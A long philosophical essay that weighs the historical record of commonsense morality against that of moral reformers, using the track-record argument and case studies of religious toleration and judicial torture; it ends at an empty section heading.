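# Commonsense Morality and Moral Reformers: Who Has Been Right in the Past?

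## What does it mean to compare commonsense morality with moral reformers?

Philosophers use "commonsense morality" to mean the moral judgments that most people in a society hold without deriving them from a theory. For example, most people today think you should keep a promise even when nobody would notice you breaking it. Few could name the general principle behind that judgment, and few feel they need one. The content of commonsense morality changes over time. Most people in many societies once accepted slavery, the persecution of heretics, court-ordered torture, the legal subjection of wives, the punishment of sex between men, and cruelty to animals, all of which are now widely condemned.

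A reformer here is anyone who worked to change a practice while most people still accepted it, whether philosopher, believer, victim or campaigner. Moral philosophers are interested in reformers partly because of the track-record argument, which holds that if people who reasoned about ethics in a certain way were right early, and more than once, we have some reason to trust that way of reasoning now. Those who use the argument usually intend it to favour systematic theory over common opinion. Whether it does depends a good deal on what they compare with what.

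### Theorists, and reformers without a theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* describes moral theorizing as the attempt to give a systematic account of morality. A theory is revisionary when its defenders use its general principles to correct commonsense judgments that conflict with them. For example, most people see nothing wrong with taking a holiday with money that would save a stranger's life. Someone who also accepts that everyone's interests count equally has to reject either that principle or the judgment that the holiday is permissible, and a revisionary theorist rejects the judgment.

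The two theories that matter most here are utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Utilitarians hold that we should do what produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. The *Introduction to Utilitarianism* breaks this into four elements: consequentialism (outcomes determine what is right), welfarism (the outcomes that matter are gains and losses in well-being), impartiality, and aggregation (well-being is added up across individuals). Suppose a doctor has enough medicine to save either one patient with a severe case or five with milder cases, and all six will die without it. A utilitarian doctor treats the five, even if the one is her brother. Kantian ethics, named after Immanuel Kant, requires us to act on principles everyone could adopt and never to treat people merely as means. Kant's example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't.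 If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he cannot want everyone to act on his principle. He also uses the lender merely as a source of cash.

Moral theory and commonsense morality overlap more than the contrast between them suggests. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, tried to find room in his theory for commonsense principles such as truthfulness, fidelity and justice, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020). Many utilitarians advise against calculating the utility of each decision because they think doing so would be self-defeating. The rules they recommend instead often come from commonsense morality, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) notes. So a utilitarian and a neighbour who follows commonsense morality may behave alike most of the time, and only their disagreements can be evidence about which of them reasons better.

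A bigger problem with "commonsense against theory" is that it leaves out many of the reformers. In April 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned their local meeting against slaveholding by other Quakers. The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, which prints the petition, describes it as the first protest of its kind in the British North American colonies. The four men argued from the golden rule, that we should do to others as we would have others do to us, rather than from a moral theory. They insisted on applying the rule "macking no difference of what generation, descent or Colour they are."

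In the rest of the petition, the petitioners also argued from beliefs their readers already held. Quakers condemned theft, and the petitioners had heard that many of the Africans were stolen, so they asked whether buying a stolen man was any better than stealing him. Quakers forbade adultery, yet some of them took enslaved wives from their husbands and gave them to other men. Pennsylvania offered liberty of conscience, which many in Europe lacked, and the petitioners thought it should offer liberty of the body too. Passengers at sea dreaded being captured by Turkish ships and sold into slavery, and the petitioners thought it worse for Christians to enslave people. They even asked whether the enslaved did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them in slavery.

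It is hard to say whether the four Germantown Quakers' argument against the slave trade counts in favor of commonsense morality or moral reformers. Their premises were widely shared, but most colonists did not extend them to Black people and so did not share the conclusion. Commonsense morality contains both general maxims and verdicts on particular practices. The two can conflict, and reformers like these Quakers use the maxims to challenge the verdicts. A systematic theorist does something similar but more ambitious, since she wants a few principles from which all her other verdicts follow, while the Quakers needed only one conclusion about one trade. When reformers of this kind reached the right view early, their success supports consistency and a wider moral circle (the set of beings whose interests a society counts as mattering for their own sake), but it does not obviously support systematic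 theory.

To say that any reformer was right is to claim that moral progress occurred, meaning that a change in moral belief or practice was an improvement. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) points out that such claims are relative to an earlier time. Nearly all democracies now give women the same vote as men, which is progress over the early twentieth century even if politics remains unjust in other ways. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change an improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* contrasts realists, who see progress as the discovery of moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, with pragmatists such as Philip Kitcher, who see it as solving problems in living together, with no fixed destination. The philosopher Dale Jamieson starts instead from paradigm cases, such as the abolition of slavery, that any acceptable measure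 must count as progress. He concedes that the choice of cases may reflect the liberal culture of his own time, which is close to the objection that claims of progress are circular because we call past views wrong only by assuming present ones are right.

### The charge against common sense

In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that commonsense morality seems to have a "horrible track record". Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote partly to explain why people in his circle hold unusual moral views. His evidence is a passage by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who recalls that people once regarded beating one's wife and children as a father's duty and hanged men for homosexuality, and that American mobs tortured and burned people at picnics well into the twentieth century. Karnofsky thinks most people,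 whatever their politics, rely on intuitions that their peers have cultivated in them. Although these intuitions have changed since 1850, people still arrive at them in the same way, so he expects much the same risk of moral error today.

Karnofsky's alternative has three parts. Systemization means choosing a small number of principles one deeply believes and deriving everything else from them. "Thin utilitarianism" means using consistent weights to compare any two benefits or harms. If saving a life has weight *w* and sparing someone a dust speck in the eye has a tiny positive weight *e*, then sparing more than *w*/*e* people the speck does more good than saving the life. He leaves out much that people associate with utilitarianism, including the views that pleasure is the only good and that the end justifies the means, and he keeps personal rules against deceiving people and breaking his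 word. The third part, sentientism, is the view that any being able to feel pleasure and suffering counts, whether a foreigner, a farm animal or a digital mind.

Karnofsky thinks that general principles can do better than case-by-case judgment because some of our intuitions are sound and others are distorted. People find it convenient to believe that their own nation or sex is superior, and they absorb conventional beliefs that may have begun as somebody else's self-serving ones. They also mistake disgust at unfamiliar people for moral insight, and judge complicated policies by picturing one person whom the policy would help or hurt. Nobody can check thousands of separate intuitions for these distortions, but people can scrutinize a handful of principles for years and choose those that look least like products of their time. Karnofsky compares such principles to the law of gravitation, which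 is most clearly more reliable than gut feeling about falling objects in unfamiliar situations, and to written law, which leaves less room for a judge's moods and interests when it is applied consistently.

The point about scrutiny seems to me the strongest of these, but people who choose principles have the same upbringing as people who trust their gut, and any distortion that survives the choosing will affect every verdict they derive. The analogy with gravitation is weaker, because physicists can run experiments, while a moral theorist who gets a strange result has mostly other intuitions to check it against. The historical record matters so much to the argument because it is the nearest thing available to an experiment. Karnofsky's main example is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, who opposed slavery and favoured equal rights for women and the decriminalization of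 homosexual acts long before most people did. Critics doubt that utilitarians as a group have so good a record.

Karnofsky never fully endorsed the package. In a footnote he agrees that the track-record point is "far from a slam dunk", and that utilitarians may have been ahead of their time for reasons other than utilitarianism; perhaps the theory attracts people who also tend to judge well. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said he had laid the view out partly to argue against it later, and that sentientism might be its weakest part. Later, in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he described himself as "less than half into it" and regretted the title of the series. His main objection was now to impartiality. If the universe may be infinite, any gift to charity may help infinitely many people and harm infinitely many, and the total depends on the order in which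 the effects are added, so equal concern for everyone yields no verdict. He still held that commonsense morality had done badly, even though he doubted the proposed replacement.

### How likely is it that we are wrong now?

The philosopher Evan Williams makes a more careful version of the charge in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (closer to death or slavery than to insult) that is large in scale and for which many people share responsibility. He gives two arguments that his own society, the contemporary United States, is probably in the middle of one without knowing it.

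Williams argues inductively from other societies to ours. He holds that nearly all of them oppressed people by race, sex, religion or birth, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, and that many of those responsible sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks the first generation to get everything right is more likely to have parents who got nearly everything right. He admits that he is no historian and that much of this is his own impression, but a critic would need to find a fair number of innocent societies to undermine the argument.

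The disjunctive argument needs no history. A society can go wrong about who has moral standing, about what harms them, about just punishment, about what it owes the distant poor, and on many of these it can go wrong in either direction. Suppose you are 95% confident, of each of 15 practices, that it is not catastrophically wrong, and suppose the 15 judgments are independent, so that learning you were mistaken about one would tell you nothing about the others. Your confidence that none of them is catastrophic should then be

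0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

which leaves about a 54% chance that at least one is.

That result depends on the judgments being independent. If all 15 rest on one shared premise and are right or wrong together, the chance that none is wrong goes back up to 95%. If instead the possible errors exclude one another, so that at most one can be real, the risks add up to 15 × 5% = 75%, and the chance that none is wrong falls to 25%. Real moral judgments show some of both patterns. A society that is wrong about which beings count will probably be wrong about several practices at once, but as Williams notes, a country cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.75 in every case; correlation affects whether they occur singly or together.

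The assumed 5% risk that each practice is unacceptable matters more. At 99% confidence in each practice, the chance that all 15 are acceptable is about 86%, and there is less reason to worry. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and some practices on it would carry more than a 5% risk. The inductive argument supports the disjunctive one here, because anyone who claims 99% confidence has to explain why it is better founded than the Romans' confidence was.

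Williams writes for fellow moral realists, and says that a reader who denies moral facts can dismiss all the catastrophes at once. But the argument may still apply to some of these readers. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, calls himself a "quasi-realist", someone who thinks morality is not objective but still cares what he would conclude after learning and reflecting more. A quasi-realist can make the same calculation for the chance that this learning and reflection would leave him appalled by something he now accepts.

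Neither argument shows that theorists would do any better. Both would hold even if systematic philosophers had a worse record than the people around them. Williams's remedy is faster intellectual progress and institutions that are easy to change, which favours no particular theory.

### What a record can measure

"Being right early" can refer to several different achievements. One is anticipation, which means holding a later-accepted view before it was common, whether or not anyone listened. Another is influence, which means helping to change law or opinion. The Germantown Quakers anticipated later opposition to slavery but had almost no influence at the time. Their monthly meeting found the matter too weighty to meddle with, and the quarterly meeting passed it to the Yearly Meeting at Burlington, New Jersey, which voted to take no stand. Karnofsky said "You can be right ahead of time and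 be really useless" when he and his interviewer recalled that they had seen the COVID-19 pandemic coming but had managed to do nothing about it.

A reformer can also influence moral change without having anticipated it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Appiah argues that many people in Britain believed the slave trade was wrong long before Parliament abolished it, and that feelings of collective honour and shame supplied the momentum for abolition. If he is right, someone who joined the cause late but made the British ashamed may deserve more credit for the law than whoever first argued that the trade was wrong.

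A fair score must also count the errors a thinker endorsed, though posterity tends to remember only the insights. Karnofsky quotes a passage in which Peter Singer describes Plato's argument that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or raze their houses, and should do these things only to non-Greeks. A list of early insights would include only the first half of that argument. Suppose a philosopher departs from common opinion forty times and turns out to be right six times. He anticipated six reforms, which is more than most people manage, but anyone who followed him throughout would have gone wrong thirty-four times.

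So the charge against common sense has to be assessed one practice at a time. For each practice, we need to know what most people thought, which is harder to discover than what educated people published. We also need to know who dissented first and on what grounds, since an appeal to scripture or sympathy doesn't count in favor of utilitarianism, even where a utilitarian would have agreed. Finally, we need to know which theorists defended the practice, which attacked it, and what eventually changed law and opinion, which may have had little to do with anyone's arguments.

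## Who argued against religious persecution before toleration was accepted?

In medieval and early modern Europe, nearly all rulers and clergy, and probably most ordinary people, thought the state should punish heretics, meaning Christians who stubbornly rejected the church's doctrine. Goldie (2010), in *Locke on Religious Toleration*, warns against attributing this view to unthinking bigotry. Clergymen defended punishing heretics in many treatises and sermons, and after the Reformation Protestants did so as readily as Catholics.

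### Persecution as charity

In *Letter 93*, written in 408, the North African bishop Augustine defended imperial laws that punished the Donatists, a breakaway church, with fines and exile. His correspondent Vincentius, who led a small Donatist splinter group, had objected that nobody should be forced into righteousness. Augustine replied with a parable from Luke's Gospel, in which a host who wants his house full tells his servants to "compel them to come in". He also compared the heretic to a man delirious with fever who is running to his death. If a friend ties him up, the man will think the friend cruel until he recovers, and then he will be grateful.

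Augustine had once agreed with Vincentius. He had thought Christians should fight only with arguments, because force would fill the church with people pretending to be Catholics. His fellow bishops changed his mind by pointing to results, starting with his home town, whose people had left Donatism for fear of the emperor's edicts and now detested it. Converts told him that fear had made them examine a question they had been too lazy to look into. He believed them, though living under those laws gave them a strong reason to sound grateful.

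Eight centuries later, Aquinas extended the argument to execution in *The Summa Theologica*. He argued that princes put counterfeiters to death for corrupting money, which supports the life of the body, and that heretics deserve death even more because they corrupt the faith, which gives life to the soul. The church warns a heretic twice out of mercy. If he persists, it gives up hope of converting him and hands him to the secular court to protect everyone he might infect. A heretic who repents, relapses and repents again may do penance, but he is still put to death, because sparing him would make others bolder. Aquinas thought charity requires us to wish people eternal life before bodily life, and to prefer the good of many to the good of one.

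Aquinas's argument for executing heretics is hard to fault if you grant its premises. An execution takes some years of life from one man, while a successful heresy could deprive thousands of people of eternal life. Aquinas was as systematic as any moral thinker of the Middle Ages, and his system led him to endorse what rulers were already doing, whereas someone with no theory and a strong dislike of burning people would have reached a better conclusion.

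### Opponents before Locke

In October 1553 the government of Geneva, with John Calvin's support, burned the Spanish physician Michael Servetus for denying the Trinity. Sebastian Castellio, a Protestant scholar who had once been Calvin's friend, responded the next year in *About Heretics*. He observed that Jews, Turks and Christians all condemn robbers and traitors, but Christians quarrel among themselves about baptism and free will. If these doctrines were obvious, he argued, Christians would agree about them as readily as nations agree that there is one God. Without denying that false belief was dangerous, he argued that no one could be sure enough of a disputed doctrine to kill for it. He still thought that a person who denied God altogether deserved everyone's abhorrence.

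The Anabaptist David Joris, in a plea for Servetus's life, asked how many people would be left on earth if every sect could kill those it considered heretics. He would have allowed banishment at most. He also cited the parable of the farmer who lets weeds grow among his wheat until the harvest. But Aquinas had already argued that the parable applies only where nobody can pull up the weeds without also pulling up the wheat, so scripture alone was not going to settle the matter.

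Castellio's most famous sentence is that killing a man is not defending a doctrine, it is killing a man. He wrote it in 1554, but according to *Religion and violence* it did not appear in print until 1612, in Holland, so it cannot have changed anyone's mind in the sixteenth century. Nicolas Zurkinden, the chancellor of Bern and a friend of Calvin's, also had doubts about persecution. Myllykoski quotes a letter of February 1554 in which Zurkinden told Calvin that he was one of those who would rather hold back from using the sword against enemies of the faith. Zurkinden was right, but he put his view down to his own ignorance or timidity.

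The seventeenth-century writers went further. Roger Williams, a Puritan minister banished from Massachusetts, argued in *The Bloudy Tenent of Persecution* (1644) for tolerating Jews, Muslims, pagans and Catholics. He was stricter in religion than his neighbours, and wanted the state out of the church because he thought state interference corrupted true worship. Baruch Spinoza, in the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), argued that people cannot surrender their judgment even if they try, so a state that polices opinion will breed hypocrites and make enemies of its most honest citizens. But he thought the sovereign should regulate public worship.

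Pierre Bayle was a French Protestant refugee in Rotterdam whose brother had died in a French prison in 1685. Between 1686 and 1688 he published a long commentary on Augustine's text, "compel them to come in". He argued that a person who does what she sincerely believes to be wrong sins, even if her belief is mistaken. A woman who sincerely takes an impostor for her husband, for example, would do wrong to treat him as a stranger. In the same way, someone who sincerely holds a false religion ought to follow it, and a ruler who makes him renounce it makes him sin. Bayle added that if Christ had ordered the orthodox to use force, every sect would think the order was meant for it, and all would be bound to persecute one another.

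Critics replied that a sincere persecutor must then obey his conscience too. Bayle accepted this and said it was a reason to argue persecutors out of their mistake. This is a weakness in his argument, because an appeal to sincerity doesn't protect a heretic from someone who sincerely believes in burning him.

### Locke and Proast

John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in Holland in 1685 and published it in 1689. He gave three reasons why the care of souls is not the government's business. First, God did not give rulers that job, and the people could not have, because nobody can hand over the choice of what to believe. Second, governments work by force, which can make people attend church but cannot make them believe. Third, rulers disagree about religion, so even if force could change minds, at most one country would be forcing its people towards the truth. The rest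 would be forcing theirs away from it, and salvation would depend on where people were born.

Locke thought governments exist to protect life, liberty, health and property, and may regulate religious practice only on those grounds. In his example, a man who may kill his own calf for dinner may also kill it as a sacrifice. The government may forbid all slaughter so that herds can recover from a plague, but it may not forbid sacrifices just because it thinks God dislikes them.

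The Oxford clergyman Jonas Proast replied within a year in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*. He agreed that force cannot convince anyone, but thought it could work "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore. He observed that most people get their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, grow fond of it because it is theirs, and read only their own side's books. Moderate penalties might make such people ask whether their religion was worth the trouble, an effect of fear that Augustine had described thirteen centuries earlier. Proast rejected burning and maiming, partly because cruelty puts people off the religion it is meant to promote.

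Proast is right about this, as compulsory schooling shows. A school can't force a child to believe Pythagoras's theorem, but it can make her sit through a proof that may convince her. Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, calls Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing". According to Tate, Locke gave up the claim that persecution is irrational when he answered Proast in further letters, though he had other arguments left.

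Proast defended penalties as a way to make people think about religion. Locke replied that they fell on the wrong people, because English law had punished dissenters, including those who had thought about religion for years, and left alone churchgoers who had never thought about it at all. Locke also repeated his point about rulers. Proast wanted force used only for the true religion, but every ruler believes his own religion is the true one, so in practice Proast's rule would allow the king of France to penalize Protestants.

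This last argument seems to be the one that survives. A persecutor can still insist that he happens to be right, but he cannot recommend his principle to other rulers without endangering people of his own faith. The claim about belief doesn't answer Aquinas's main reason for executing heretics, which was to stop them from spreading heresy. Execution does that whatever the heretic believes when he dies. Locke had to answer that reasoning with his view that governments exist only for worldly purposes, which Proast treated as a mere "Hypothesis".

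### Whom Locke would not tolerate

Locke said that no pagan, Muslim or Jew should lose civil rights because of his religion. He excluded atheists because he thought that promises and oaths could not bind someone who did not fear divine punishment. Goldie notes that Spinoza and Bayle disagreed. Locke also excluded anyone who would not teach toleration of others. Taken strictly, this excluded much of Europe's clergy, including Proast.

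Locke also opposed tolerating any church whose members, by joining it, put themselves at the service of a foreign prince. His example is a Muslim in a Christian country who owes blind obedience to the Mufti of Constantinople, who in turn obeys the Ottoman emperor. Readers would have thought of Catholics and the pope. He also refused to tolerate people who taught that a king forfeits his crown if his church excommunicates him, or that nobody need keep promises made to heretics. Protestants attributed both doctrines to Rome, and as evidence of the second they cited the case of Jan Hus, whom the Council of Constance burned in 1415 after he had been promised safe passage.

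Locke objected to Catholics' political doctrines, not their worship. He thought the belief that bread becomes the body of Christ was absurd but harmless. Goldie concludes that Catholics could have qualified for toleration by giving up those doctrines, and eighteenth-century Catholics used Locke's argument to show that they did not hold them. But many English Catholics had never done so, and Locke's rule required them to prove it. Public opinion later became more tolerant of Catholics than Locke had been. A York publisher dropped the passages from an edition of 1788, three years before Parliament granted Catholics toleration.

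### What ordinary people did and believed

In the last few decades, historians have looked for toleration in everyday life rather than in books. Kaplan (2007), in *Divided by Faith*, describes how Catholics and Protestants lived together in places where no authority approved of toleration in principle. Some worshipped in private houses, and others crossed a border to attend services. Diarmaid MacCulloch, in his review of the book for Times Higher Education, *Enduring efforts to embrace dissenters* (2007), retells the story of Biberach, a Swabian town where Lutherans and Catholics have shared the parish church since 1548. They worship at different hours and installed a clock with two faces, one towards the nave and one towards the choir, so that neither side would overrun.

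It is harder to say what the people of Biberach believed. Neither side was strong enough to throw the other out, and people can share a building while believing each other damned. Peter Steinfels, in an article on Kaplan in HNN's *Benjamin J. Kaplan*, explains why heresy alarmed ordinary people as well as bishops. They thought God rewarded or punished whole communities, so one household's error might bring flood or famine on everyone. Kaplan even argues that toleration declined between about 1550 and 1750, when Castellio, Bayle and Locke wrote.

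Better evidence of belief comes from Spain, Portugal and their colonies. In *All Can Be Saved*, Schwartz (2008) used Inquisition records to find lay people who said that anyone could be saved in his own faith, whether Christian, Jewish or Muslim. Without any theory, they had reached a more generous position than Locke, who never denied that there was only one way to heaven. The book's publisher describes them as "no small segment" of the population. But court records cannot show what proportion of people held this view, because they overrepresent those who said shocking things aloud. Many of these people were tried because a shocked listener reported them.

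Neighbours sometimes went beyond informing and turned to violence. In Paris in 1572, after the king ordered the killing of Protestant leaders, Catholic townspeople joined in and murdered Protestants across the city. In *Charitable Hatred*, Walsham (2006) finds both forbearance and hostility in English communities between 1500 and 1700, and rejects the idea of a steady rise from persecution to toleration. People who had lived peaceably beside a Catholic or a Quaker for years might turn on him in a political crisis. In a review, *Charitable Hatred, or the Trouble with Tolerance in Early Modern England*, thehistorywoman notes that Christians of the time had a moral duty to correct error, so a man could feel that he was failing his neighbour by leaving him alone.

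### War, interest and argument

Rulers often tolerated dissenters because they could not defeat them. The Peace of Augsburg ended a round of religious war in Germany in 1555 by letting each prince choose his territory's religion, but it gave very few rights to anyone else. Trade and immigration also encouraged toleration. Proast complained that some people valued commerce above everything else.

Exhaustion from war explains less of the rise of toleration than people often suppose. After its civil wars, England restored the monarchy in 1660 and then jailed dissenters. Hundreds of Quakers died in prison. Many people blamed the wars on religious fanatics and wanted more religious uniformity. The young Locke was one of them, and he wrote two tracts defending the government's right to impose it. By 1667 he had changed his mind. Goldie thinks his move to the household of the politician Lord Ashley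 probably mattered most, but Locke had also visited Cleves, in Germany, where he was astonished to see Lutherans, Calvinists and Catholics worshipping openly and living in peace. Augustine had also revised his principles after seeing what a policy did, but he came to support religious coercion.

The *Letter* did not bring about legal toleration in England either. Parliament passed the Toleration Act in May 1689, before the English translation came out, and gave freedom of worship only to Protestant dissenters who accepted the Trinity. Hutchinson and Stanton trace the idea that Locke masterminded that settlement to eighteenth-century writers. His influence came later, through more than two dozen editions by 1800 and through Americans such as Thomas Jefferson. Arguments probably did more to make toleration last than to start it, since a king who tolerates people only because he cannot crush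 them has no reason to continue once he can. Louis XIV, for example, revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected French Protestants, in 1685, when he was strong enough to do without it.

No profession has a clearly better record than the others. Aquinas and Castellio were both learned Christians, but only Castellio opposed persecution, and the lay people of Europe included both Schwartz's tolerant Spaniards and the Paris mob. Those Spaniards have the best claim to have been right without help from philosophers, but they were dissenters, so their example gives little support to the commonsense morality of their time. There is little support for systematic theory either, since Aquinas and Spinoza both built systems and reached opposite conclusions about heresy. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics did not yet exist, so neither contributed. The early opponents of persecution mostly reasoned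 as the Germantown Quakers did about slavery, by asking their readers to imagine somebody else treating them the same way.

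## Did Enlightenment philosophers end judicial torture?

Judicial torture is torture that a court orders to make a suspect confess or name accomplices. From the thirteenth century until the eighteenth, it was a legal and routine part of criminal procedure in most of continental Europe. Popular histories usually credit Enlightenment philosophers with ending it.

### Why courts tortured suspects

Before 1215, a court that could not tell whether a man was guilty could make him carry a hot iron and leave the verdict to God. The Fourth Lateran Council banned such ordeals, and jurists trained in Roman and church law had to find a substitute. They did not trust judges to decide guilt at their own discretion. Under their system, which historians call Roman-canon law, a judge could impose a death sentence only if two reliable eyewitnesses testified or the suspect confessed, however strong the circumstantial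 evidence was.

Suppose neighbours see a man run from a house with a bloody knife, and the watch finds the dead woman's purse in his coat. An English jury could hang him on this evidence, but a court in Milan or Nuremberg could not, because nobody saw the blow. Jurists there called such evidence a half proof, and it entitled the judge to torture the man for the confession that would complete it. The judge was supposed to avoid leading questions and ask for details that only the killer would know. The confession counted only if the suspect repeated it later, away from the rack, but if he took it back, the judge could torture him again.

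In a passage that Friedman quotes in *The Origin of the Law of Torture*, the legal historian John Langbein argues that this system grew out of caution. The jurists tried harder than anyone before them to prevent mistaken convictions, and they "had set the level of safeguard too high." Without torture, they could convict hardly anyone except people who repented or who committed crimes in front of witnesses. If they had given up torture and changed nothing else, they would have had to release most secret murderers. Kesper-Biermann (2018), in *Security, Transnational Law and Emotions*, adds that officials thought torture was the only way to clear the innocent as well as to punish the guilty. Able jurists defended torture for reasons at least as intelligent as Aquinas's reasons for executing heretics.

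### The critics

Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit, heard the confessions of women condemned as witches and came to believe they were innocent. In *Cautio Criminalis*, which he published anonymously in 1631, he explained how the courts found so many witches. Judges treated a confession under torture as proof of guilt, but if a woman held out, they said the devil had helped her and treated that as proof too. They then tortured her to make her name other witches, and tortured the women she named. Spee thought the same methods would also convict judges and clergy of sorcery, though he never denied that witches existed.

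Christian Thomasius, a jurist at the University of Halle in Prussia, supervised a dissertation in 1705 that attacked torture in general. It argued that torture punished people before anyone had proved them guilty, often more painfully than the sentence for the crime would have, and that Christian courts should abandon it.

In 1764 Cesare Beccaria, a twenty-six-year-old Milanese nobleman, made the most famous attack on judicial torture in *Of Crimes and Punishments*. He argued that if the court knows the suspect is guilty, it does not need his confession, and if it does not know, he is innocent in the eyes of the law and it has no right to hurt him. A Roman-canon jurist could have replied that a judge might be certain of a man's guilt and still need the confession, because the law forbade him to convict without one. Beccaria's argument therefore persuades only someone who is also willing to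 change the law of proof.

Beccaria's better argument is that torture measures how much pain a man can bear, which depends on his muscles and nerves. A man on the rack confesses when he can't bear any more, so the robust escape and the feeble are condemned, whether or not they committed the crime. Beccaria said a mathematician could do the job better than a judge, by calculating how much pain it would take to make a given innocent man confess.

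Suppose a court tortures 100 suspects, 70 of whom are guilty, and half of the guilty and half of the innocent confess. The judge gets 35 true confessions and 15 false ones. A suspect who has confessed is 70% likely to be guilty, the same as before he was tortured, so the court has learned nothing from the confessions. It will execute the 15 innocent people who confessed along with the 35 guilty ones.

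Defenders of torture could answer that only the guilty can say where they hid the knife. This is fair when the crime leaves something to find and the questioner doesn't reveal the details, though it did not help the accused witches Spee wrote about. Beccaria also argued that a court is more likely to be torturing an innocent person than a guilty one, because most people obey the law. This argument is weaker, since courts did not pick their suspects at random.

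Beccaria also wanted punishment to be less severe but more certain. He argued that a punishment is harsh enough when the harm it does the criminal outweighs what he hoped to gain, allowing for his chance of getting away with it. For example, a thief who stands to gain ten crowns and expects to be caught half the time needs to face a loss of more than twenty. If the police catch nine thieves in ten, a loss of twelve is enough. Beccaria called anything harsher than necessary tyrannical. He thought severity backfires, because a man who already faces the worst penalty may commit further crimes to avoid it, and because people get used to cruelty. He wrote that after a hundred years of breaking criminals on the wheel, the wheel frightens people no more than prison once did.

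Voltaire came to the subject late. In 1762 a court in Toulouse convicted Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, of murdering his son to stop him from becoming a Catholic. The executioner crushed Calas's bones and stretched him over a cartwheel. Voltaire campaigned until the authorities overturned the verdict, but his objection was to religious prejudice. The historian David Bell notes in the London Review of Books that Voltaire did not at first think the wheel worth mentioning. He denounced it as inhuman some years later, after he had read Beccaria and written a commentary on his book.

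### Old objections and new penalties

Sweden and Prussia restricted judicial torture before Beccaria wrote against it. This is evidence against the Philadelphia lawyer Peter Du Ponceau's claim, made in 1824, that torture would not have disappeared from Europe if Beccaria had not written. Sweden's code of 1734 forbade judges to torture anyone into confessing, though it let them try harsher imprisonment. Frederick II of Prussia restricted torture in 1740, within days of becoming king, when Beccaria was two years old. He kept it for treason and multiple murders, according to Cambridge University Press' *A New Enlightenment Reclassifying the Death Penalty as Torture* (2022), but gave up those exceptions in 1754. Beccaria cited Sweden and "one of the wisest monarchs in Europe" as precedents. Thomasius, who taught law in Prussia for more than thirty years, is more likely to have influenced Frederick.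 Beccaria probably had more effect on rulers who acted later, such as the Grand Duke of Tuscany, who abolished torture in 1786.

According to Pihlajamäki's *The Painful Question* (2007), Langbein calls the traditional story a "fairy tale" and points out that the objections to torture were centuries old. The Roman jurist Ulpian had warned that some people can endure any torture while others will tell any lie to escape it. Continental lawyers read that warning as students and later ran courts that tortured people.

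Langbein argues that torture was declining long before anyone abolished it, because the penalties had changed. The old law required full proof only for the ordinary punishment of a serious crime, which was usually death. On strong evidence short of that, a judge could impose a lesser "extraordinary" punishment without a confession. This power became far more useful in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when states began to sentence criminals to forced labour, transportation and prison. If there was strong evidence against a suspect, a judge could now send him to the galleys without having to torture him first.

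Sweden is a good test of the idea that torture depended on a particular kind of law. Pihlajamäki studied about 2,000 criminal cases from lower courts in Finland, which was then part of Sweden, and reports that almost no collection of Swedish court records shows systematic torture. The main exceptions were some witchcraft trials. But he did find torture in Livonia, a Baltic province under the same crown, where the law was closer to Germany's and professional lawyers sat as judges. Swedish country courts, which relied heavily on local farmers, did better than the professional lawyers. The farmers may not have understood the morality of torture any better, since nobody had trained them in a system that required it. But Swedish kings did give moral reasons against it. Before 1700 they were telling courts that torture was unreliable, and that it was better to leave a suspect to God's judgment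 than to torment and condemn the innocent.

Langbein explains why judges tortured less, but not why rulers banned the torture that remained. In 1740 Frederick still thought torture useful enough to keep for the worst crimes, but he later gave it up anyway. An Austrian code of 1769 let judges impose lesser penalties on weaker evidence, but they still needed a confession or two witnesses for a death sentence. Until 1788 French courts could torture condemned prisoners for the names of their accomplices. No change in the law of proof could have made that unnecessary, because the prisoners had already been convicted. Judges in some German states evidently still wanted confessions in the early nineteenth century, since Kesper-Biermann notes that these states punished suspects for lying or "disobedience", which served much the same purpose as torture.

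The historian Lynn Hunt attributes the turn against torture to a change in people's feelings. The American Prospect's *Rights Became Human* quotes her view that "imagined empathy" is the foundation of human rights. Novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) and Rousseau's *Julie* (1761), let readers share the private thoughts of servants and middle-class girls. Around the same time, Hunt argues, people began to regard the body as inviolable and stopped seeing public suffering as a religious rite. She thinks educated opinion on torture reversed within a couple of decades. Voltaire's second thoughts about the wheel fit her account, but they fit equally well with the view that Beccaria persuaded him.

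Prussia is also a problem for Hunt, since Frederick issued his order in June 1740, five months before Richardson published *Pamela*. England, where Richardson wrote, had stopped using torture a century earlier. Bell asks why the rights of man appealed so strongly to peasants and artisans who read no novels, while the leaders of the counter-revolution did read them. Samuel Moyn, reviewing Hunt in The Nation, traces compassion for bodily suffering to medieval devotion to the wounded Christ and his mother. If he is right, that compassion coexisted with judicial torture for centuries.

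Hunt explains better than Langbein why the bans lasted. In 1834 the German jurist Karl Theodor von Welcker wrote that no lawyer or official dared to defend torture any more, because everyone would call him a barbarian. Langbein's account gives no reason to expect that disgust. New penalties probably made torture easier to give up, and the critics gave a few monarchs a reason to do so, but much of the revulsion came after the bans. Even then, it did not stop police from torturing people in secret.

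### What the reformers wanted instead

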